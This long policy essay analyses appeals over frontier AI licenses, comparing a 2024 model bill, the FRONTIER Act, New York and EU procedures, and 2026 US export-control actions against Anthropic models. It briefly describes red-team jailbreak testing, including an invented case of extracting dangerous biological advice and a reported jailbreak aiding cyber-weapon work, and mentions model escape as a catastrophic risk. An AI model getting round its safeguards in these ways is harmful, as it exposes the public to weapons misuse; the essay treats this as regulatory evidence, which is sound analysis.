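# License appeals for frontier AI: technical bodies, judges or mixed panels

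## What an appeal over an AI license has to decide

A license for a frontier AI model is official permission that a developer needs to train, hold or release one of the most capable models of its day. Governments already license other technologies that can do great harm. An aircraft maker needs a certificate for its design, a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug, and a power company needs a permit to build a reactor and a license to run it. Some applicants who are refused a license will contest the decision. Regulators in those fields have long faced the question of who should hear such appeals. It is new in AI, where it came up in concrete terms in a 2024 model bill (a draft statute offered to lawmakers).

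Training a model, holding its weights and releasing it could each require a license. Training is the computation that produces the weights, the billions of numerical parameters that encode what a model has learned (Just Security, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). Release can mean publishing the weights, after which anyone can run and alter the model, or offering access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how such rules would fare in American courts, places the license requirements at training, publication of the weights and API access. A license to hold the weights would cover the time between training and release, when theft is a main worry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry schemes by the Washington think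 tank CSIS, found that nearly all of them call for security measures such as protecting the weights.

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires such a license by statute. The EU's AI Act requires model evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reporting, according to WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes*. The laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has three serious frontier AI proposals before it but has enacted none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the administration already does by order.

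### From application to court

A developer applies for a license by submitting test results and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough for the proposed use. Agency staff examine the file and may run their own tests. The agency then grants the license, refuses it or attaches conditions, and it may also suspend a license later. A developer that disagrees with the decision can appeal to another body, inside or outside the agency. Judicial review usually comes last. The court examines whether the decision was lawful and generally does not decide the matter afresh. If it finds a serious flaw, it will often remand the case, which means sending it back to the original decision-maker. Meanwhile, the developer may ask for a stay, an order that suspends the decision until the appeal is over.

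The standard of review determines how wrong a decision must be before a reviewing body may overturn it. In a full rehearing (de novo or merits review), the body decides the whole matter anew. Under the substantial-evidence standard, it leaves a finding in place if a reasonable person could have reached it on the evidence in the record. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, it overturns a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors the legislature did not intend it to consider, went against the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. Mark and Scher take that list from *State Farm*, a 1983 US Supreme Court case. Since the Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, American federal courts have exercised their own judgment on the meaning of statutes.

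Under the middle two standards, the reviewer defers to the agency, accepting its reasonable judgment even where the reviewer might have decided differently. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on what statutes mean, but not on test results.

### Four kinds of question

A single appeal can raise questions of technical fact, acceptable risk, statutory meaning and procedural fairness. These require different skills, and the disagreement over who should hear appeals is largely about which questions matter most.

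Technical fact covers what a model can do and how reliably anyone has measured it. Some of this is fairly clear-cut. As Just Security points out, either a particular software vulnerability exists and the model exploits it, or not. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are much more contested. A model's behavior also changes with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), what users type, and the other systems it connects to. Competent people can therefore disagree about a result, though further testing should reduce their disagreement.

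Disputes over what a statute means arise most obviously over which models it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several attempts at a definition. An early version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. The final version dropped the performance test and required both the 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. A model could easily meet one of these definitions but not another. Counting operations keeps a coverage dispute short, while a performance test requires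 whoever interprets the statute to weigh benchmark results, and so to decide technical facts as well as legal meaning.

Procedural fairness means notice of the case, a chance to answer it, an unbiased decision-maker and stated reasons. According to Mark and Scher, American courts weigh three things to decide how much of this the government owes: the importance of the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken result together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's own interest, including the burden of those safeguards. A company must first show a legitimate claim of entitlement, which requires more than a hope. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would find such a claim in a model that does not yet exist, although they warn that money already spent preparing it could create an expectation of entitlement. A developer who loses a license it already holds therefore seems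 to have a stronger claim to a hearing than one who never got permission to train.

Acceptable risk is harder to place, because engineers cannot settle it alone, even though agencies tend to express it as a number. *Science and Trans-Science*, a 1972 paper by the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains why. It coined the term "trans-science" for questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. Weinberg's main example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, roughly the annual limit for the public at the time, should raise the rate by half a percent. Checking that directly, at the 95% confidence level, would take about eight billion mice. Another example was a catastrophic reactor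 accident, to which engineers assigned a probability of perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. Nobody can run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years to confirm such a figure, or prove that the calculation included every way a reactor can fail.

Those questions are beyond science because the experiments needed to answer them are impractical. Weinberg added that other questions are beyond science because individual human behavior varies too much to predict, or because they concern what is valuable, which no measurement can decide.

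All three reasons apply to an AI model's safeguards. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that no more than one attempt in a million gets past them, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. Automated testing might well supply that many, but it cannot guarantee that they resemble the attempts of real attackers, who will choose their methods after release and learn from one another. Even if the failure rate were known exactly, someone would still have to decide whether the public should accept it. Raising the pass mark produces more false denials, where the agency refuses a model that is safe enough, and fewer false approvals, where it licenses a model that is too dangerous. Experts can try to estimate how often each error will happen at a given mark, but they cannot determine from the data how many false denials a country should accept to avoid one false approval.

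Experts on nuclear reactors have disagreed about this. Until shortly before Weinberg wrote, Soviet engineers built pressurized water reactors without containment shells because they thought the accident a shell guards against was not credible. American reactors had shells and many layers of other safety systems. Weinberg attributed the difference partly to disagreement over how effective the shells were and partly to different views of how safe is safe enough. He also attributed some of the greater American caution to the public's access to the debate.

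He wanted plainly scientific questions settled by experiment, analysis and peer criticism. Where neither existing knowledge nor reasonably quick and cheap research could answer a question, he thought the best alternative was an adversary procedure, a formal hearing at which opposing sides can cross-examine each other before someone with power to decide. He left choices that depend mainly on values to politics. He had reservations about hearings because lawyers' questions are good at showing whether a witness is honest but poor at showing whether the witness is competent. Still, he thought hearings push scientists to admit the limits of their knowledge, which scientists with a position to defend are often reluctant to do.

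Weinberg's category is probably too broad for licensing. A letter in reply in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters a good deal for AI because many tests are only a few years old. A tribunal that treats an immature test as a matter of opinion may vote on a question that a year of research would have settled. Better technology can also ease a dispute. Weinberg noted that the quarrel over radiation limits subsided once manufacturers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the permitted amount or less. Similarly, a developer who brings a model's failure rate close to zero would have little reason to argue about the pass mark.

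### An invented case

This example and its figures are invented. A developer called Tarn applies for a permit to release a model. The agency's testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards and obtain dangerous biological advice. They succeed 30 times, a rate of 3%. The agency refuses the permit because its internal limit is 1%. Tarn appeals on four grounds: the test method was unsound, the agency never published the limit, the statute does not cover the model, and one of the evaluators used to work for a rival.

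The complaint about the test method is mainly one of technical fact. Tarn argues that the testers scored vague or incomplete answers as successes. It cannot plausibly blame bad luck, because 30 successes in 1,000 independent attempts point to an underlying rate of roughly 2% to 4%, well above the mark. The dispute is about how the testers scored the answers and which attacks they tried, and specialists could largely resolve it by rereading the transcripts. But they could not settle whether the permit system should guard against someone who gets a single try, and succeeds 3% of the time, or someone who can make a hundred independent tries, and has about a 95% chance of at least one success. That is partly a question of acceptable risk.

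Tarn's complaint about the unpublished pass mark is one of procedural fairness, because Tarn had no notice of the standard it had to meet. It also has a statutory argument, since Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat certification criteria as general rules, which an agency must ordinarily publish for comment before adopting. Neither argument challenges the level of the mark, so if Tarn wins, the agency can propose 1% openly, hear objections, adopt it and refuse the permit again. Whether the mark should be 1% or 5% is a question of acceptable risk, which Tarn would have to raise separately.

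Whether the statute covers a model is a question of statutory interpretation. Suppose the statute covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Tarn used 9 × 10²⁵ on the training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training text, so the total exceeds the threshold only if the second figure counts. Engineers can verify both numbers and explain what the generated text was for, but they have no special authority over whether "training" in the statute includes making the training material. Winning on this point would also help Tarn more than winning on any other, because a model outside the statute needs no permit and its remaining complaints would be moot.

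The evaluator's old job raises another issue of procedural fairness, the requirement of an unbiased decision-maker. Any tribunal can establish the basic facts: when the evaluator left the rival, whether any shares or promises remained, and how much influence the evaluator had over the result. It is harder to establish whether the conflict made a difference. Suppose this evaluator made 400 of the 1,000 attempts and had 18 of the 30 successes, a rate of 4.5% against 2% for everyone else. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about one time in forty. Bias could explain it, but so could skill. Without those 400 attempts, the model still fails, with 12 successes in 600. A statistician might say that the refusal should therefore stand, while a lawyer might answer that a biased evaluator's involvement invalidates the decision regardless of the remaining results.

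A body that conducts a full rehearing would have to decide whether a 3% failure rate is too dangerous, even though Tarn does not directly raise that question. The body could not grant or refuse the permit without adopting its own pass mark. A court applying the arbitrary-and-capricious standard would ask only whether the agency had given a reasoned explanation for choosing 1%.

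## How AI bills divide the decision between agencies, panels and courts

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, raised the question of AI license appeals with its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The model bill, called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would create a federal agency with power to grant permits, monitor hardware and act in emergencies. In *RTFB*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) went through the bill section by section and showed how an application would move from the agency to the courts.

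### Panels of "AI Judges"

The bill sorts models by how much concern they raise. Developers of "high-concern" models need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment, and they must apply again if they substantially change the model. A model is of high concern if it has any capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities are at or very near the frontier. A dispute over whether a model is of high concern would therefore depend on technical evidence as well as the wording of the statute. The rule for medium-concern models is simpler to apply. Developers must test them every month during training and stop if a model reaches 80% on any specified benchmark.

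The agency's head, the Administrator, appoints a pool of human "AI Judges". Three of them, drawn at random, decide each application with the help of private technical evaluators. They have 60 days, although the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet this deadline. They can grant the permit, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A developer whose application is refused can appeal to a fixed board, which *The Dawn of Regulation*, a commentary on the bill, calls the Artificial Intelligence Appeals Board, and then to the courts.

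The board chooses its own standard of review, so it can consider one issue *de novo* and defer to the panel on another. This would let it concentrate on the weakest parts of a panel's work. But a developer preparing an appeal could not tell in advance which issues the board would consider afresh and which the developer could win only by showing that the panel had made a serious mistake.

Much would depend on who the judges were. The title "judge" suggests a lawyer, but the work is largely scoring safety plans, which is closer to engineering. Lawyers would rely heavily on the private evaluators, who might then effectively decide many applications without having a vote. Engineers would need less help with the tests but more with the statute. The bill bars the agency's senior officials from owning AI stocks or having worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. A similar rule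 for evaluators would prevent complaints like Tarn's about the tester who used to work for a rival, but it would shrink an already small pool of people who know how to test these models.

The panel scores each application against published considerations. For a training permit, these include how well the developer can predict the model's capabilities, whether it will halt if the predictions fail, and how it will keep the model from escaping during training. For deployment, they include evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", the developer's ability to shut it down, and the danger that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The panel also considers the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Under the bill, the agency sets the passing score.

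Mowshowitz disliked this. A developer might spend a fortune preparing a model and then lose on a total that nobody could have predicted, and officials could use reputation as an excuse to favor insiders or punish a company they disliked. He wanted more hard requirements, but he recognized that without discretion, rules must be much stricter for everyone to stop developers who are determined to get around them.

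Scoring makes appeals harder to decide. If an agency publishes a pass mark of 1%, an appeal body can check whether the testers counted correctly and used the published figure. It has much less to check if a panel gave a developer four points out of ten for reputation. It could accept the score because the panel's reasons were tolerable, or substitute its own impression, but no experiment would show which number is right. This discretion also weakens a developer's claim that it is entitled to a permit, and therefore its claim to a hearing.

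Open-weight models would probably produce the first difficult appeals. A developer that publishes weights cannot trace users, withdraw the model or stop others from training its safeguards away, and such a model would score zero on five of the eight deployment considerations, according to Mowshowitz. Yet the bill forbids automatic determinations and requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open development fairly. A developer whose open-weight model scored badly could therefore argue that the panel had in effect applied a blanket ban. The complaint would be procedural, but a board could hardly resolve it without judging how dangerous the model was.

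Applying would also carry a legal risk. A developer that trains a model after the agency has refused it a permit commits a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. One that uses or improves a frontier model without ever applying commits a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz thought the difference created bad incentives. A refusal would expose a developer to the heavier penalty, so even a company with little interest in the permit might have reason to appeal.

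### Objections to the 2024 design

Mowshowitz thought random panels were bad for both business and safety, because the result would depend partly on which judges an applicant drew. If 30% of a large pool of judges would approve a model, a random panel of three, deciding by majority, would approve it about 22% of the time. A developer that lost could submit nearly the same application again and draw three new judges, and Mowshowitz saw no easy solution to this. He also doubted that having a random panel issue something close to a pass or a fail would encourage developers to cooperate with the agency in good faith.

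The lottery still keeps the Administrator from sending a favored company to friendly judges, and keeps the company from lobbying its panel before it applies. American courts commonly assign judges at random for similar reasons. The fixed appeal board could reduce the inconsistency if it published its reasoning and panels had to follow it. But it would correct only the decisions that somebody appealed, and a developer that had drawn a lenient panel would have no reason to appeal.

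Mowshowitz objected more broadly that the structure guards against the wrong kind of error. Criminal courts let defendants appeal, and protect them from a second trial after an acquittal, because the priority is to avoid punishing the innocent. He argued that the priority with frontier models should be never to let a developer train or release a dangerous one by mistake. Yet the bill gives the developer several chances to win, before the panel, the board and the courts. He suggested lowering the requirements and allowing fewer attempts.

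This argument is strongest for appeals in which a new body scores the same evidence again, and weaker for those that expose a bad measurement, since agencies that correct their measurements should make fewer mistakes in both directions. It also depends on whether anyone can appeal an approval. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, praised it for giving a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge an Administrator who was not cautious enough. Robins thought disagreements under the bill would tend to favor refusal, almost the opposite of Mowshowitz's reading, but worried that confidentiality rules could stop the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest from acting. An official who cannot see or disclose the important test results would have difficulty appealing.

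Another reader doubted that judges should decide license appeals and suggested two alternatives. Specialists could decide on technical grounds, with judges intervening only to ensure a fair process. Or a mostly technical committee could decide, with a non-voting legal expert checking that it complies with the law. Both proposals separate questions that the 2024 bill gives to a single board. In either case, the specialists would decide how much risk is acceptable, unless a legislature or a minister had already set the limit.

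Courts would have had to rule on constitutional objections to the bill whoever sat on its appeal board. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would require advance government permission for something the Constitution protects. If a court found part of the statute unconstitutional, and striking it out would leave the law ineffective, the bill required the court to amend that part to reduce major security risks as far as the Constitution permits. The policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt read this as an attempt to put the law beyond the courts' reach, while Mowshowitz thought it was sensible. The provision fits poorly with the rest of the bill, which would create an agency to write safety rules but have judges redraft them, a task for which they are poorly equipped.

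The Responsible AI Act, a revised bill published by the Center for AI Policy in 2025, based permits on audits by independent private firms instead of a fresh examination by a panel. That should help an agency that is short of testers. But a refused developer would now be disputing an audit, and an agency or board could not judge the complaint properly without obtaining the auditor's transcripts and methods or repeating some of the tests. If developers chose and paid their own auditors, they could look for a lenient one instead of depending on which panel they drew. Auditors would then be under pressure to grant false approvals, which no developer would appeal.

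### The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, also gives private examiners a large role. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it grew out of a longer draft the two had released earlier, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and, as of September, no step beyond referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

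The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) licenses examiners, which it calls independent verification organizations, but does not require a license to train or release a model. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must hire one of these organizations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop or deploy a frontier model, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

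A firm that wants a license as a verifier submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The plan sets out the firm's benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will follow up on problems, and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the firm is independent of the AI industry. Regulations must provide for one or more expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking verifiers' licenses. The panels would have no vote on licenses, and the bill gives them no part in decisions about individual models.

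Once hired, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will deal with any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. This exchange allows more cooperation than the 2024 bill's panels, and gives the developer notice of criticism and a chance to answer it well before anyone considers stopping the model. The bill provides no appeal against a verifier's opinion, but an adverse opinion has no direct effect on the model. The bill fines developers for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or report properly, but not for openly rejecting a recommendation. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

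The verifier's main test is whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The verifier, a private firm, would therefore have to decide, for example, how many useful medical discoveries justify a small chance of a mass poisoning. Technical qualifications do not help much with that decision because it is largely a question of values.

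A verifier would have reason to be cautious, because the Under Secretary must revoke its license if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. But the developer hires the verifier and could presumably hire another, which encourages leniency. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent. It contains no separate appeal for a firm whose license the Under Secretary denies or revokes.

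### The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders

A developer's right to a hearing comes from section 8, which allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Imminent" means present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with biological or cyber weapons or the model's escape from its developer's control.

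Tarn would be in a much better position under this bill than under a permit system, because it could release its model without asking and the government would have to justify stopping it. A 3% failure rate in tests would be evidence, but the Secretary would also have to connect it to a present or impending catastrophe. Tarn could still dispute whether the bill covered its model. The bill's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, but the bill does not mention the computing used to produce artificial training text.

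The Secretary decides alone. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who runs the specialist office, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A final order requires a written finding with reasons, and also a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question. This condition is a weakness in the bill, because a Secretary who publishes good methods takes on extra work that a Secretary who publishes none avoids.

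In an emergency, the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. Before the order takes effect, the developer gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too urgent. In that case, the developer gets the chance to fix the problem promptly afterward. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

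The developer has 10 days after receiving the order to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", which is not one of the usual American standards. After *Loper Bright*, judges would probably decide for themselves what it means.

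Under the FRONTIER Act, a hearing officer designated by the Secretary "may" conduct the hearing. The bill does not require the officer to be a judge or an engineer, to come from outside the department, or to have had no part in the original decision. The developer gets notice, evidence and a chance to answer, but the Secretary, who issued the order, makes the final determination on whether it was justified and has an obvious reason to avoid admitting a mistake.

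The deadlines are better designed. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 10. The decision is due by day 40. The provisional order expires on day 45, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while that order is in force and only after deciding the developer's case. If the Secretary delayed past day 45, the order would lapse, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. A developer that asks for a hearing on day 1 can shorten the process, because a provisional order also expires seven days after the hearing decision.

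A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If the developer loses, the Secretary can dismiss a later application that does not rest largely on new facts. These rules suit AI fairly well because a model's safeguards can change in weeks. A developer that has retrained its model can submit new test results to the Secretary without proving that the original decision was wrong.

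Courts cannot suspend or review a provisional order before there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. Once there is a final order, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the case. It must set a schedule within 10 days, and the order remains in force during the case unless the court rules otherwise. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary and capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Either side then has 30 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in the same city. A developer cannot challenge a final order's validity when the government sues to enforce it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million, with every day counted separately, and willful violations can bring up to 10 years in prison.

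If the Secretary stops a model with a provisional order and lets it expire without issuing a final one, the developer appears to have no way to ask a court the ordinary question of whether the evidence supported the order. Forty-five days is a long time for a company about to release a product, and the model may be out of date by the end. A limited right to ask a court whether the Secretary had followed the basic steps would close this gap without asking judges to assess the model.

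The bill does restrain the government in another way. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal actor, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another power for the same purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could go straight to the district court.

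### New York and the European Union

New York's A3356, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, would make the state responsible for licensing. The state's general rules for licensing hearings apply when a statute requires a hearing and does not provide otherwise. Under those rules, an agency's own members or its designated hearing officers may preside. The agency must base its decision on the record and support it with substantial evidence, and the party that started the proceeding bears the burden of proof. The agency can suspend a license immediately if public safety urgently requires it, but it must then start proceedings promptly. The losing party generally has four months to challenge the decision in court.

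These rules come from fields in which a state licenses thousands of people and businesses. They give a developer a more formal hearing than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does, but they add little expertise. A hearing officer who usually deals with real-estate brokers could run a fair hearing on Tarn's complaint about the biased evaluator but would need a lot of help with the transcripts.

The EU's AI Act, unlike the other texts here, is already law. Under the Act, the European Commission supervises the most capable models through its AI Office and can act against them after the fact, but it does not license them in advance. It also decides which models pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer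 can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new and detailed reasons. The American bill has a similar rule against resubmitting the same case.

A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The alert must give reasons. It allows the Commission to open an assessment but does not oblige it to reach any particular conclusion. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The experts therefore have more influence at the start of a case than the FRONTIER Act gives its advisory panels, but they do not hear appeals.

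If the evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first try to negotiate, and it can make the developer's promises binding. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts a measure. If the developer refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the developer has a right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings first.

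Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, starting in its lower court, the General Court. They normally have two months to do so, and the decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. The court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under EU law, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase them. It can annul other decisions if they are unlawful, and the Commission must then decide again.

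So the court can most fully review the amount of money, a subject judges have plenty of experience with. Taking a model off the market may cost the developer far more, but the court cannot replace the Commission's view of what the safeguards should be with its own. This division is reasonable if the Commission's evaluation is sound. If it is not, the developer cannot appeal to a second group of specialists who could repeat the tests, and must persuade generalist judges that the Commission made a serious error.

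| | First decision | Appeal before court | Main deadlines | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 | Three randomly drawn "AI Judges", helped by private evaluators | Fixed board, which may rehear any issue | 60 days for the first decision | Courts, after the board |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing under the Secretary, who also makes the final determination | 10 days to request a hearing, 30 to decide it; orders last 45 days, then 90 | D.C. federal courts; arbitrary-and-capricious standard; final orders only, apart from constitutional claims |
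| New York's general licensing rules | State agency | Hearing before agency members or an officer the agency designates | Prompt proceedings after an emergency suspension; four months to sue | State courts; substantial evidence after a required hearing |
| EU AI Act | European Commission; a scientific panel can raise alerts | None; the developer can answer before the decision and later ask for reassessment of a systemic-risk designation | Normally ten working days to respond; two months to sue | EU courts; full review of fines, legality of other decisions |

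## The US restrictions on AI models in 2026 and the appeals open to developers

While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration began to control the release of AI models under powers it already had. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) described the final version as narrower than many in Washington had expected. The order set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the process covers, and the government may classify the tests used to make that decision (Fortune, 2026).

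The order expressly did not create a license. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the order as saying that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market.

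### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the department sent a letter requiring Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get an export license before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

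Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for something it could previously export freely. The letter takes effect immediately, and the department does not have to propose a rule or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad.

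The letter gave Anthropic little reasoning to contest. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals in general. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The government's reasons came mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. If he was right about the danger, there was a good case for acting fast, because a formal notice period would have given attackers time to use the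 jailbreak. Suspending a hosted model is also easy to reverse, so a mistaken suspension would probably do less harm than a mistaken delay.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Critics asked why Commerce had singled out one company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

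Specialists could have resolved much of this quickly by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks, with and without the jailbreak, and comparing the vulnerabilities each model found. If GPT-5.5 had done as well, the order against Fable 5 would have added little security. Officials would still have had to decide whether to restrict both models or neither, which is a question of acceptable risk. The urgency justified acting before anyone ran this comparison, but it is hard to see why it justified never giving Anthropic a hearing at which it could request the comparison.

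Commerce eased the order two weeks later. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners, named in an attached list, to use Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News (2026) reported, and access returned on July 1. Another developer could not test its own model against a standard as general as "appropriate safeguards". A published decision explaining what had satisfied the department would have helped every company planning a release.

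### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce's export powers also might not cover people who only send prompts to a model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign employee who handles a model's weights would probably fall under this rule, but an ordinary user of Fable never receives the weights. To restrict such users under the rule, Commerce would have to show that answering a prompt "releases" the model's technology.

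Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch. In 2016, the Commerce Department said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

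Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is unclear why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with Fable a controlled release.

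Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might contain such information, for example on software for cyberattacks. This would justify restricting those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them, so the argument again depends on the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce's letter was about the models and did not mention individual answers.

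An appeal would therefore have raised a technical question (how well the filters worked and how much a rival could learn by distillation) and a legal one (what "release" means). Commerce withdrew the order before anyone independent of the government had decided either question.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI accepted restrictions without receiving an order. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

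The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic had made such requests hard to refuse, and that the "voluntary" system was therefore in practice a license. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns or valued good relations with it, so the evidence of pressure is circumstantial. But an informal request leaves a developer with even less recourse than a secret letter, because nobody has to make a written finding and a developer that agrees to wait has no decision to appeal. If the developer later sued, the government could argue that the company chose to delay the launch.

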